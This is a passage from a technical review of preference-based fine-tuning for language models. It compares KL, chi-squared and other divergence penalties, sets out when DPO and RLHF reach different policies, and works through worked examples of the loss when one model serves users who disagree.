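Recent experiments mostly concern training with *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks whether an answer to a maths or coding problem is correct. Such training often improves a model's first attempt but reduces *pass@k*, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attribute this drop to using either a reverse KL penalty or, as is common, no penalty. They trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with several divergences.

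These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on database queries. The first two columns are for test problems of the same kind as the training data. The last column averages pass@k over six sets of maths problems that the model was not trained on in this experiment.

| Training | Queries, one attempt | Queries, pass@16 | Maths, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 60.35 |
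| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 52.37 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 48.45 |
| Forward KL method | 60.4 | 71.6 | 60.98 |
| Jensen–Shannon method | 62.8 | 72.4 | 60.23 |

On database queries, reverse and forward KL performed almost equally well. On maths, the reverse KL model lost about 12 points, while the forward KL model lost none. The gap was smaller when Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths itself. Average pass@k rose from 65.4 before training to 68.0 with reverse KL, 70.4 with forward KL and 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon.

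Li and colleagues changed more than the divergence, though. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each problem and separated out the problems that the model usually solved. Their methods apply the penalty only to those problems, using correct answers, and drop it for the harder ones. With forward KL, this amounts to training on the model's old correct answers alongside reinforcement learning. When they applied the Jensen–Shannon method to the whole dataset, pass@16 rose to 76.6, but the score on one attempt fell to 57.4, below GRPO's. The experiment is therefore good evidence for rehearsing what a model can already do, but weaker evidence for any one divergence.

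*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) also studies reasoning models, but trains them towards a fixed target distribution, which separates the choice of target from how the model is fitted to it. In this setting, forward KL preserves more diversity than reverse KL but loses some precision, and α-divergences cover the range between the two. Implementations labelled "reverse KL" can also differ from one another. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how each variant of the KL penalty must be weighted for its training loss to have the exact gradient when the samples come from an older policy.

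### Chi-squared and over-optimisation

Besides variety, another reason to replace reverse KL is *over-optimisation*, in which a policy's score under the reward model keeps rising while its real quality falls. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak to prevent this and that chi-squared is the right penalty.

Their argument starts from the fact that a reward model learns from responses that π_ref gave. Let e(y) be the size of its error on response y. A new policy's average error is the average under π_ref of u × e, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

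average error under π ≤ √(average of u² under π_ref) × √(average of e² under π_ref)

More data reduces the second factor. A chi-squared penalty controls the first factor, because the average of u² equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (u − 1)². The chi-squared divergence therefore measures how far a policy can move before the reward model's accuracy on its own data becomes a poor guide to its accuracy on the policy's outputs.

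Huang and colleagues get a barrier by adding KL to half the chi-squared divergence, which gives the slope u + log u. Their method, χPO, is DPO with this slope in place of the logarithm and with extreme values clipped. Giving the KL term any smaller positive weight leaves their guarantee unchanged. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the best policy's ratios are at most of order 1 + R_max/β, whereas under KL they can be of order exp(R_max/β). For R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, these expressions equal 21 and roughly 500 million.

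Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which the data can't show which of two rare responses is good. Suppose there are 100 comparisons, and one familiar response has a reference probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have probabilities of 0.005 each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. All other responses have a reward of 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then swap their rewards. With this mistake and β = 0.1, DPO's policy gives the bad response 60% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.26. χPO's policy gives the bad response 3% of the time and averages 0.47. Raising β can increase DPO's average to about 0.42 at best. But Huang and colleagues show that even with the best β, DPO's average reward approaches the familiar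 response's reward of 0.5 exponentially more slowly than χPO's does as the number of comparisons grows.

Their general theorem compares χPO with any chosen policy π′. With n comparisons and a suitable β, χPO's expected true reward falls short of that of π′ by at most a constant times

V e^(2R_max) × √(C log(N/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here N is the number of policies that the model could represent, and V limits the reward gaps that those policies can imply. C is the average of π′/π_ref under π′, which is 2 for a policy that always gives a response with reference probability 0.5. The important feature is that C depends only on π′. The corresponding guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, even if nobody wants that policy.

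The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the language model can represent the best policy under the mixed penalty. The β needed for the √C bound depends on C, but a β chosen without knowing C still gives a bound with C in place of √C. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind without the Bradley–Terry assumption, when preferences may even be cyclic.

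Their only test on language models, which they call preliminary, used a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged how often each summary beat a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is far more forgiving of a small β or overlong training. Some of that is simply a stronger penalty at the same β, and with good settings the two methods are level within the margin of error. The evidence supports χPO as insurance against bad settings more than as a way to get a better model.

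### Learning from fresh comparisons

χPO works with a fixed dataset, whereas Wu and colleagues analyse training on new comparisons. In each of T rounds, the learner receives a prompt, samples two responses, sees which one a person prefers and refits the reward. Wu and colleagues assume Bradley–Terry choices, rewards between 0 and 1, and a finite set of candidate rewards that includes the true one. They also rely on the closed form, so f must be a barrier with an invertible slope.

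Their first sampling scheme rests on optimism. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses that the data says little about, so the policy tries them. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the previous round's policy. The total regret over T rounds is at most of order

(1/β) × K × d × log(N_R T/δ)

where N_R is the number of candidate rewards, d measures how much new comparisons can still surprise the learner, and K depends on the divergence. Total regret usually grows like √T in problems of this kind, but here small errors in the reward barely matter, because the objective is flat near its maximum. The regret from one round is proportional to the square of the reward error. Squared errors shrink roughly like 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds grows like log T. Wu and colleagues describe their bound as logarithmic, although d can grow too. For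 rewards that are linear in known features, their own estimate of d is also of order log T, which would make the product (log T)².

The bonus takes a lot of computation, so the second scheme samples responses according to how much a reward error would change the policy. That sensitivity is proportional to π_ref(y)/f″(u). Under reverse KL, this gives the current policy. Under forward KL in the headache example, with the rewards above and β = 1, the scheme would sample A about 90% of the time, compared with 62% under the best policy. Because a badly wrong reward estimate could keep a response from being sampled, the scheme sometimes draws one response from a version tilted towards high estimated rewards and the other from a version tilted towards low ones. The regret of the resulting policy falls like 1/T, but the proof only covers the limit of large T and gives no threshold for how large T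 must be.

The constant K in the first bound is the largest value of 1/(u f″(u)), the proportional rate at which a ratio changes with reward. K is 1 for reverse KL and below 1 for chi-squared plus KL. For forward KL, K is the largest ratio that any candidate reward can produce. In the one-in-a-million case that is about 900,000, which makes the logarithmic bound very weak.

Wu and colleagues tested both schemes in simulations with ten possible actions and no language model. The sensitivity-based scheme did best, though sampling from the current best policy was competitive. Chi-squared plus KL gave smaller regrets than KL alone, as expected from the constants. But each regret is relative to the best value under its own penalty, and the mixed penalty is stronger at the same β, so a smaller regret doesn't mean that people would prefer the responses.

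## When do trained models depart from the formula?

The closed form gives the best policy among all possible distributions over responses. In practice, a network can represent only some of these distributions, the number of comparisons is limited, and training ends after a finite number of steps. Under these conditions, PPO and DPO can produce different policies even though both start from the same formula.

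### Two directions of the same distance

With the usual reverse KL penalty, a policy's regret is β × KL(π‖π⋆), so maximising the regularised objective within a limited set of policies means minimising KL(π‖π⋆) over that set. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO instead minimises KL(π⋆‖π). The paper calls KL(π‖π⋆) reverse KL and KL(π⋆‖π) forward KL. Both measure distance from the optimum π⋆, whereas the forward and reverse KL penalties discussed earlier measure distance from π_ref.

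The proof concerns a generalised DPO loss. For each prompt, we draw K responses from π_ref and compute two probability distributions over them, one by applying softmax to their rewards divided by β and the other by applying softmax to their log-ratios log(π/π_ref). The loss is the cross-entropy between the two, and its gradient approaches that of KL(π⋆‖π) as K grows. Ordinary DPO uses K = 2 and a human choice instead of rewards, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

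*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves a similar result for ordinary pairs. With unlimited data, DPO finds the policy whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to people's real ones. The distance is again a KL divergence with the real probabilities as its first argument, and each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the dataset.

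Both divergences are zero only at π⋆, so RLHF and DPO have the same optimum if the network can represent π⋆. If it can't, RLHF's approximation to π⋆ is mode-seeking and DPO's is mass-covering.

### A model with one parameter

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with an example of three responses. Suppose one answer to the headache prompt recommends paracetamol and another recommends ibuprofen, each with the right dose. A third, muddled answer gives one drug with the other's dose. The rewards are 3, 3 and 0, and the reference policy gives each answer a third of the probability. The model has a single parameter t. Before normalisation, it multiplies the paracetamol answer's probability by e^t and the ibuprofen answer's by e^(−t), and leaves the muddled answer's unchanged. It therefore can't favour both good answers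 over the muddled one.

These are the results for β = 0.5, with an equal number of comparisons for each pair:

| Policy | Paracetamol | Ibuprofen | Muddled | KL(π⋆‖π) | KL(π‖π⋆) | Regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π⋆, out of the model's reach | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 2.80 |
| DPO, t = 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.40 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| RLHF with the true reward, t ≈ 5.9 | 99.7% | 0.0007% | 0.3% | 5.24 | 0.69 | 2.45 |

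DPO leaves the model where it started, because comparisons between paracetamol and the muddled answer push t up exactly as hard as comparisons between ibuprofen and the muddled answer push it down. RLHF gets rid of the bad answer but loses one of the good ones with it (t ≈ −5.9 would do equally well). Shi, Song and colleagues show that collecting fresh comparisons from the current policy doesn't fix DPO in cases like this.

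Gopalan and colleagues use the same one-parameter model to show that DPO can lower the average reward. They set the rewards of three responses to 2, 3 and 1, and almost all the comparisons are between the first and third. DPO raises the probability of the first response to match people's choices. Because the model has only one parameter, this lowers the probability of the second response, which has the highest reward. With β = 1, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. RLHF with the true reward reaches 2.42. A different mix of pairs would help DPO here, but more data wouldn't, since the example already assumes unlimited comparisons and people who choose exactly as Bradley–Terry predicts.

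A real network has billions of parameters, but π⋆ is also far more complicated. A language model chooses one token at a time, so to follow π⋆ it has to estimate at every token how good the reference policy's possible continuations would be. A reward model only scores finished text. Shi, Song and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to fall short of its target. The shortfall is hard to measure because nobody can compute π⋆ for a real language model.

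### Does the direction matter in practice?

Ji and colleagues propose EXO (efficient exact optimisation), which minimises reverse KL without reinforcement learning by swapping the two sets of probabilities in the generalised DPO loss. For human comparisons, it replaces the label "A won" with a probability slightly below one, because reverse KL would otherwise be infinite.

They trained Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the reference model's and with the ones people had preferred in the dataset.

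| Method | Learned from | Win rate against reference model | Win rate against preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Comparisons | 57.0% | 30.5% |
| EXO | Comparisons | 83.0% | 55.0% |
| DPO, generalised | Reward model | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| EXO | Reward model | 88.5% | 64.0% |
| PPO | Reward model | 77.0% | 52.0% |

The performance gap between EXO and generalised DPO is the best evidence that the direction of the divergence matters, since both were trained with the same reward model. The gap between EXO and standard DPO when both are trained directly on preference comparisons is harder to interpret, because EXO softens the labels. This gives it a finite target for the difference in reward, which standard DPO lacks, and that alone could account for some of the improvement. EXO's lead over PPO presumably comes from easier optimisation. It can't come from the direction of the divergence,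 because both methods are designed to minimise reverse KL.

### When the reward model is the weak part

RLHF has a weakness of its own, because it can only be as good as its reward model. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion. Shi, Song and colleagues work out which method wins when data are unlimited and optimisation is perfect:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
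|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent π⋆ | Both reach π⋆ | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy can't | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

The top right cell reverses the earlier example. The policy is now unrestricted, but the reward model always scores the muddled answer halfway between the two good ones. The reward model fits people's choices best when it gives all three answers the same score, so RLHF leaves the policy at the reference, while DPO finds π⋆.

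They also tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, with a harmlessness classifier as the true reward. RLHF did better than DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen, while DPO did better when the reward model could train only its last block and output layer. These results match the table, although the models are small and these DPO runs collected fresh comparisons.

### Finite comparisons and stopped runs

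With limited data, DPO has a further disadvantage. Shi, Song and colleagues consider responses of two tokens whose reward depends on only k of d features. Because of this sparsity, a reward model's squared error can fall to about k log d / n after n comparisons. DPO's error is at least of order d/n, because the policy has to learn the value of the first token given everything that might follow, and that value can depend on all d features. If d = 1,000, k = 50 and n is a million, then, ignoring constants, the reward model's error is about 0.0003 and DPO's is at least 0.001.

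The proof is not decisive, because the k log d / n rate needs a method that searches for the best set of k features, which is impractical when d is large. For the practical alternative, the paper proves only √(k log d / n), or about 0.02 in this case, which is worse than its upper bound for DPO. The paper's experiment, which gave GPT-2-large between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, is more persuasive. As the data shrank, a reward model recovered people's preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did.

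DPO can also depart from the formula because of how the data are labelled. Its derivation assumes that the data show how often people choose each response, say A over C 95% of the time. Datasets usually label each pair only once, so the recorded frequency is 100%, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the implied reward gap grows. If the network is flexible enough, no finite gap minimises the loss, and how far the policy moves depends on when training stops. That fits the summarisation test of χPO, in which DPO did worse after extra passes over the data.

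A reward model trained on single labels can overfit in the same way. Once the reward model is fixed, though, PPO has a definite target and can only stop short of it. Stopping early keeps the policy closer to the reference, as raising β does, but the resulting policy may not be the exact optimum for any β. Policy-gradient methods learn from responses they sample, so they tend to raise the probability of common good responses before rare ones.

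### A condition that fails half the time

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the two methods share an objective only under a condition on the reference policy. For every pair in the dataset,

log[π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)] > −(R(y_w) − R(y_l)) / β

The condition requires the RLHF optimum to give the response people preferred a higher probability than the one they rejected. It fails if the reference policy favours the rejected response too strongly for the reward to compensate. In the original headache example, the reference favours C over A, although A has the higher reward. The RLHF optimum favours A at β = 3 but C at β = 4.

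To show that the condition is necessary, Yang and colleagues take a pair that violates it and raise the winner's probability slightly above its value under π⋆. This lowers the DPO loss, so π⋆ doesn't minimise it. However, the loss falls because every label for the pair favours the same response, not because the pair violates the condition.

If all the labels favour A over C, the DPO loss is 0.049 at the true reward gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, so DPO overshoots π⋆. If 95% of them favour A, as Bradley–Terry predicts, the losses are 0.19 and 0.24, and DPO stops at π⋆. These figures are the same at β = 1, where the condition holds, and at β = 4, where it doesn't. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues themselves accept that the substitution behind DPO works either way. Whether or not the condition holds, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the label frequencies are realistic and the model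 is flexible enough, and different optima if the labels are one-sided.

The condition does identify pairs for which the RLHF optimum itself still favours the response that people rejected. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violate it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. We should expect a figure near half, because the left side of the inequality, which compares the probabilities of two whole texts, had a standard deviation of about 47, while the reward term on the right averaged only 0.20. In practice, the condition tests whether the reference model gives the winner a higher probability than the loser, which depends heavily on length.

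An average of 0.20 at β = 0.1 means a reward gap of 0.02, so people would choose the winner 50.5% of the time. That rate is implausibly low, so the rewards were probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. But a more realistic scale wouldn't change the result much. If people chose the winner 75% of the time, the reward term would be 11, and the condition would still fail for roughly 37% of pairs, assuming the log-ratios follow a normal distribution.

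The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for making winners likelier than losers. The resulting loss is DPO's with a margin subtracted inside σ:

margin = γ × (1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l))

where γ sets the strength of the bonus. Taken literally, this margin is astronomically large for any long text, so a practical implementation has to rescale it. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured win rates on two sets of open-ended prompts. CPO scored 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, after correction for length, and DPO scored 25.1%. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 32.6% and 28.9%. The difference was much larger when they first damaged the reference model by training it on rejected responses. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO then scored between 24% and 28%, while DPO scored between 15% and 17%.

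Those last results fit a simpler explanation that Yang and colleagues also give, which is that the DPO gradient for a pair weakens as the policy moves away from the reference. If the reference gives the winner a log-probability 47 lower than the loser's and β = 0.1, the gradient's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.01 by the time the policy makes the two equally likely. Adding a margin keeps the weight higher. But it isn't obvious that the winner should always become as likely as the loser, since a long, careful answer normally has a lower total probability than a short, poor one. Yang and colleagues also developed a version with a hard constraint and proved guarantees for it, but reported no experiments with it.

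### What the recovered reward means

Every trained model is optimal for its own implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), but whether that matches the reward the developer intended depends on the factors discussed above. A model can also perform well even though its implied reward is wrong. In the paracetamol example, the true rewards are 3, 3 and 0. The DPO policy implies that all three answers are equally good. The RLHF policy scores higher on the objective, but its implied rewards are 2.97, −2.97 and 0, which rank the ibuprofen answer far below the muddled one. A developer who used PPO can consult the reward model instead, but someone who has only the policy can't detect the error.

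Checking the implied reward against held-out comparisons would catch a reversed ranking like this one. An error of scale is easier to miss. If training stops when the log-ratios are half their proper size, the implied reward still ranks every response correctly, but the gaps between responses are half as large as they should be. If that reward were then combined in equal weights with a correctly scaled one, its effective weight would be one third instead of one half.

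## How much does one model lose when users want different weightings?

Even if a developer could train the exact optimum for any reward, users with different weightings would have different optima, and a single released model couldn't match them all. Under the KL penalty, the amount each user loses has an exact formula.

### Regret as a divergence

Write r_w for the weighted reward of a user with weighting w, and π⋆_w for the policy that is best for that user. Let S_w be the average of exp(r_w/β) under the reference policy, which is the sum S from the single-reward formula with r_w as the reward. The best achievable value for this user is β log S_w, and the regret formula for a single reward carries over too. To derive it, express r_w through π⋆_w, as DPO does, and substitute it into the regularised objective of any policy π:

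sum over y of π(y) [ r_w(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ] = β log S_w − β × sum over y of π(y) log(π(y)/π⋆_w(y))

The reference policy has cancelled, and the last sum is KL(π‖π⋆_w), so

regret of π for weighting w = β KL(π‖π⋆_w)

With many prompts, the regret is this quantity averaged over them. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows that the identity also covers infinite divergences, which arise when a policy gives a response that the reference never gives.

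Because this direction of KL is mode-seeking, a user loses fairly little when the policy leaves out good responses. If a policy drops half the probability mass of the user's optimal policy and keeps the rest in proportion, the regret is only β log 2.

### An example with three responses

Suppose people ask a model "How does a mortgage work?" and it has three possible responses. Response A is a full page, B is one sentence, and C is a short paragraph. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. The first reward, R_1, measures thoroughness and the second, R_2, measures brevity. To keep the arithmetic simple, we choose rewards whose exponentials are whole numbers:

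exp(R_1) = (8, 1, 4) and exp(R_2) = (1, 8, 4)

The rewards for A, B and C are about 2.08, 0 and 1.39 for thoroughness, and 0, 2.08 and 1.39 for brevity. For a user who weights the two equally, the average reward is 1.04 for A and B, and 1.39 for C.

Because the reference is uniform, each optimum is the list of exponentials divided by its sum. The optimum for thoroughness is 8/13, 1/13 and 4/13. The table shows the three optima, the reference policy and the regret of each for three kinds of user.

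| Policy | A | B | C | Regret, thoroughness only | Regret, equal weights | Regret, brevity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for thoroughness | 0.615 | 0.077 | 0.308 | 0 | 0.263 | 1.120 |
| Best for equal weights | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.414 | 0.297 | 0 | 0.297 |
| Best for brevity | 0.077 | 0.615 | 0.308 | 1.120 | 0.263 | 0 |
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.311 | 0.014 | 0.311 |

The compromise, C, is the likeliest response only under the equal-weights policy. Neither specialised model favours it, although both give it a fair share.

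We can check the largest regret by comparing the thoroughness policy with the brevity policy. Both give C the same probability, so C adds nothing to the divergence. A adds 0.615 × log 8 and B adds 0.077 × log(1/8), for a total of 1.120.

The last row shows that a user who only wants brevity would be much better off with the untrained reference than with the thoroughness model, and so would the equal-weights user. The equal-weights policy is safer, but it barely helps anyone who cares about only one objective. Their regret falls from 0.311 under the reference to 0.297, so they get about 4% of the improvement their own model would bring.

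### The best single policy for a known mix

Suppose a developer knows what share of users has each weighting and wants the highest average score from one model. Each user's score is an expected reward minus the same penalty, so averaging over users averages the rewards and leaves the penalty unchanged. The best shared policy is therefore the optimum of the regularised objective for the users' average reward. This policy is π⋆_w̄, where w̄ is the average weighting. The argument holds for any penalty that all users share, not only KL.

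Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, reach the same answer for user types whose rewards can differ in any way, not just in their weights. They also prove, under mild conditions, that an aggregate of users' rewards must be a weighted sum plus a constant to rank responses consistently. This is because people's choices reveal their rewards only up to a constant. In the mortgage example, scoring each response by the lower of its two rewards picks C, but adding 10 to every thoroughness reward, which changes nobody's choices, makes the same rule pick B. With an average, the added constant raises all three scores equally, so the ranking stays the same. Among weighted sums, Shirali and colleagues prefer the plain average across users because any other would count some people more than others.

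Even the best shared policy leaves a loss. Under KL, the average best value that users could get separately is β × (average of log S_w), and the best value for the average weighting is β log S_w̄. The average regret of the shared policy is the difference:

average loss left over = β × (average of log S_w − log S_w̄)

In the mortgage example, half the users want only thoroughness and half want only brevity. The value of log S_w is 1.466 for both groups and log S_w̄ is 1.169, a difference of 0.297. In the headache example, the gap between 2.21 and 1.68 means the two kinds of user would lose a little over 0.5 on average under a shared policy.

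We can also find this loss without the rewards. The best shared policy is the normalised geometric mean of the users' own optima, a result that statisticians know from combining experts' forecasts. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) gives it in a form that separates the avoidable loss from the unavoidable:

average of KL(π‖π⋆_w) = KL(π‖π⋆_w̄) − log c

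Here c is the sum of the geometric means before normalisation. The first term on the right is zero if the developer picks the best shared policy, and the second is the same for every policy. In the example, the geometric means of the two specialised models' probabilities are 0.218, 0.218 and 0.308, which sum to 0.743, and −log 0.743 is again 0.297. *Information from coincidences* (2026) derives the same identity and notes that only the geometric mean attains the minimum. A review, *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), sketches a proof using Jensen's inequality, which compares the logarithm of an average with the average of the logarithms.

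The left side is an average of divergences, so it can be zero only if π equals every user's optimum. The unavoidable loss is therefore zero only when all users have the same optimal policy. Users with different weightings still share an optimum on any prompt where the two rewards differ only by a constant. Those prompts add nothing to the loss, which comes from prompts where the rewards differ by more than a constant.

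A developer might instead send each conversation to one of the two specialised models at random. Averaged over that random choice, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.346, 0.346 and 0.308, and the regret for each single-objective user is 0.321. That is worse than the shared policy's 0.297, and slightly worse than the reference. This ordinary average of the users' optima would be the right choice if the two arguments of KL were reversed, but regret uses the policy under evaluation as the first argument of KL.

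### What makes the loss large or small

Average regret can be low even when some users lose far more than others. If 90% of users want only thoroughness and 10% want only brevity, the best shared policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.554, 0.105 and 0.341. The average regret is 0.103, but each majority user loses about 0.01 and each minority user loses 0.943. Under the equal-weights policy, every user would lose 0.297, which nearly triples the average.

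*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) measures a similar gap for each subgroup, comparing the subgroup's true reward under a single-reward model and under a model made for that subgroup. In one of its tests, the single-reward model wrote very positive sentences but ignored the requirement to be concise. The paper's gap also includes errors from fitting one reward to pooled comparisons, whereas the 0.943 above arises even though the developer knows every reward exactly.

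The strength of the penalty matters as well. With users split evenly between thoroughness and brevity, the best shared policy has these average regrets:

| β | Average regret |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.297 |
| 0.1 | 0.687 |

A strong penalty keeps every user's optimum close to the reference, so the optima hardly differ. As β approaches zero, the shared policy always gives C, and each user loses the full difference between 2.08 and 1.39. With a very small β, developers should therefore expect disagreements between users to reduce each user's reward by nearly as much as the raw rewards suggest.

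Users with similar weightings lose far less. The equal-weights policy has these regrets for users who lean towards thoroughness:

| Weight on thoroughness | Regret |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.013 |
| 0.7 | 0.050 |
| 0.8 | 0.111 |
| 0.9 | 0.194 |
| 1 | 0.297 |

Doubling the distance roughly quadruples the regret. For two objectives and a small change δ in the first weight, the regret is about δ²/(2β) times the variance of R_1 − R_2 under the policy.

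This makes a small set of models much better than one. Suppose the developer trains three policies for the mortgage question, with thoroughness weights of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and gives each user the most suitable one. No user then loses more than 0.035, whereas the worst-served users of the single policy lose 0.297.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, turn this idea into an algorithm called PALM. They prove that if no weight differs by more than δ between two weightings, a policy trained for one loses at most 2δR_max under the other, where R_max is the largest total size of the average rewards that any policy can have. In the mortgage example with δ = 0.1, this cautious bound is 0.55, while the actual loss in the table is 0.013. But the bound holds for any penalty, including none, and without a penalty the loss can grow in proportion to δ.

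PALM starts from a grid of weightings and trains a policy only where the existing ones might not be good enough. It can often decide this without training, because the best achievable value is convex in the weighting. For example, after training only the two specialised models for the mortgage question, a developer knows that no policy can achieve more than 1.466 for any weighting in between. The thoroughness model scores 0.906 for the equal-weights user, so that user's regret is at most 0.56. The true regret is 0.263, but the developer doesn't need to train a third model to find this out if a regret of 0.56 is tolerable.

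In a test with four rewards and a grid of 14,911 weightings, PALM trained 11 or 12 models (3-billion-parameter Qwen models with lightweight fine-tuning) and kept five. Across four tasks, its largest reported sets held three to six models and generally left smaller worst-case gaps than the same number of models at evenly spaced or random weightings. PALM had the advantage of choosing from more models than it kept. The gaps are measured against what the same training method could reach for each weighting, so they don't include any shortfall from the true optimum.

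Changing the weights in equal steps may not change a model's behaviour by equal amounts. Kim and colleagues found that, on the prompt "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?", equal weights on two safety-related rewards produced almost the same answer as putting all the weight on the second. Weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 produced a different answer from either extreme. They suggest that users could choose a policy by comparing example answers from a few, because it is hard to predict what a weighting will do.

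### PPO and DPO with a weighted reward

PPO and DPO, as training methods, do not cause any of these losses. If a developer gives PPO the weighted reward r_w, its objective is exactly the one that π⋆_w maximises. Shi and colleagues call this approach MORLHF (multi-objective RLHF) and use it as a baseline.

DPO takes one more step, because annotators usually compare responses on one objective at a time. MODPO, a multi-objective version of DPO, starts from the condition that the optimum for two objectives must satisfy on any pair of responses:

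β × (gap in log-ratios) = w_1 × (gap in R_1) + w_2 × (gap in R_2)

Solving for the gap in R_1 gives

gap in R_1 = [ β × (gap in log-ratios) − w_2 × (gap in R_2) ] / w_1

MODPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits it to comparisons made on the first objective. It gets the gap in R_2 from a reward model, or from a model already trained with DPO on the second objective. We can check the formula on A and C in the mortgage example. Under the equal-weights optimum, log(0.293/0.414) is −0.347. The gap in R_2 is −1.386, so the formula gives (−0.347 + 0.693)/0.5 = 0.693, which is the true gap in R_1.

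Reaching the optimum still takes suitable training. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, tracked KL(π‖π⋆) in a small simulation where they could compute π⋆. When they sampled responses from the reference instead of the current policy, their method reached the optimum but a standard KL-penalised policy gradient did not. A better algorithm can fix this failure to optimise for one weighting, but no algorithm can remove the 0.297 in the mortgage example if it has to produce one policy for both groups.

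"One policy" here means one set of probabilities for a given prompt, so a single network can still serve different weightings if it receives the weighting as an input. Some methods that Shi and colleagues compare, such as Rewards-in-Context, train one model to read the desired trade-off from its prompt. Two users with different weightings then send different prompts, and the model can in principle give each of them the right distribution. Adding "in one sentence, please" to the mortgage question does the same thing informally. The loss is unavoidable only for preferences missing from the model's input. Shirali and colleagues want a good shared policy partly because a developer often can't tell which type of user is asking, and partly because a widely accepted answer may matter more than suiting each person on questions of truth or safety.

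## What happens when comparisons from people who disagree are pooled?

To find the best shared policy, a developer needs to know each user's reward and how many users hold it. Usually the developer has only pooled comparisons, with no record of who made each one. The single reward that RLHF or DPO fits to them can differ from the average reward, which adds a second loss to the unavoidable loss from using one policy for people who disagree.

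### A reward that belongs to nobody

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, helps a minority enormously and slightly inconveniences everyone else. Suppose that 20% of the students have low incomes, and let us invent some rewards:

| Response | Low-income students (20%) | Other students (80%) | Average |
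|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the Pell Grant | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Gives other advice | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

Suppose also that each student's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Low-income students almost always choose the grant information, and the rest choose the other advice 73% of the time. In the pooled data, the other advice wins 58.5% of the comparisons. With only two responses, a Bradley–Terry fit reproduces this frequency exactly, so it gives the other advice a reward 0.34 higher than the grant information. This gap matches neither group's, and it has the opposite sign to the average gap, which favours the grant information by 1.2.

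The error occurs because σ flattens out for large reward gaps. A person with a reward gap of 5 already chooses the better response 99.3% of the time, so a gap of 10 barely changes the data. With β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the model trained on the pooled reward explains the grant only 3% of the time, and the average reward is 0.84. The best shared policy would explain it almost always, giving an average reward of 2.0.

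The identity for the average regret of a shared policy implies that pooling adds β × KL(π‖π⋆_w̄) to the unavoidable loss, where π is the policy trained on the pooled reward. In the grant example with β = 1, the unavoidable loss is 0.79 and pooling adds 0.29. But if 80% of people prefer one response by 2 and 20% prefer the other by 2, the unavoidable loss is 0.264 and pooling adds only 0.004. Pooling adds the most loss when a minority cares much more than the majority does.

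### Ranking by Borda count

With three or more responses, a single reward often can't match the pooled frequency for every pair. Write p(a, b) for the share of comparisons in which a beats b. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero gives one condition for each response a:

sum over other responses b of σ(R(a) − R(b)) = sum over other responses b of p(a, b)

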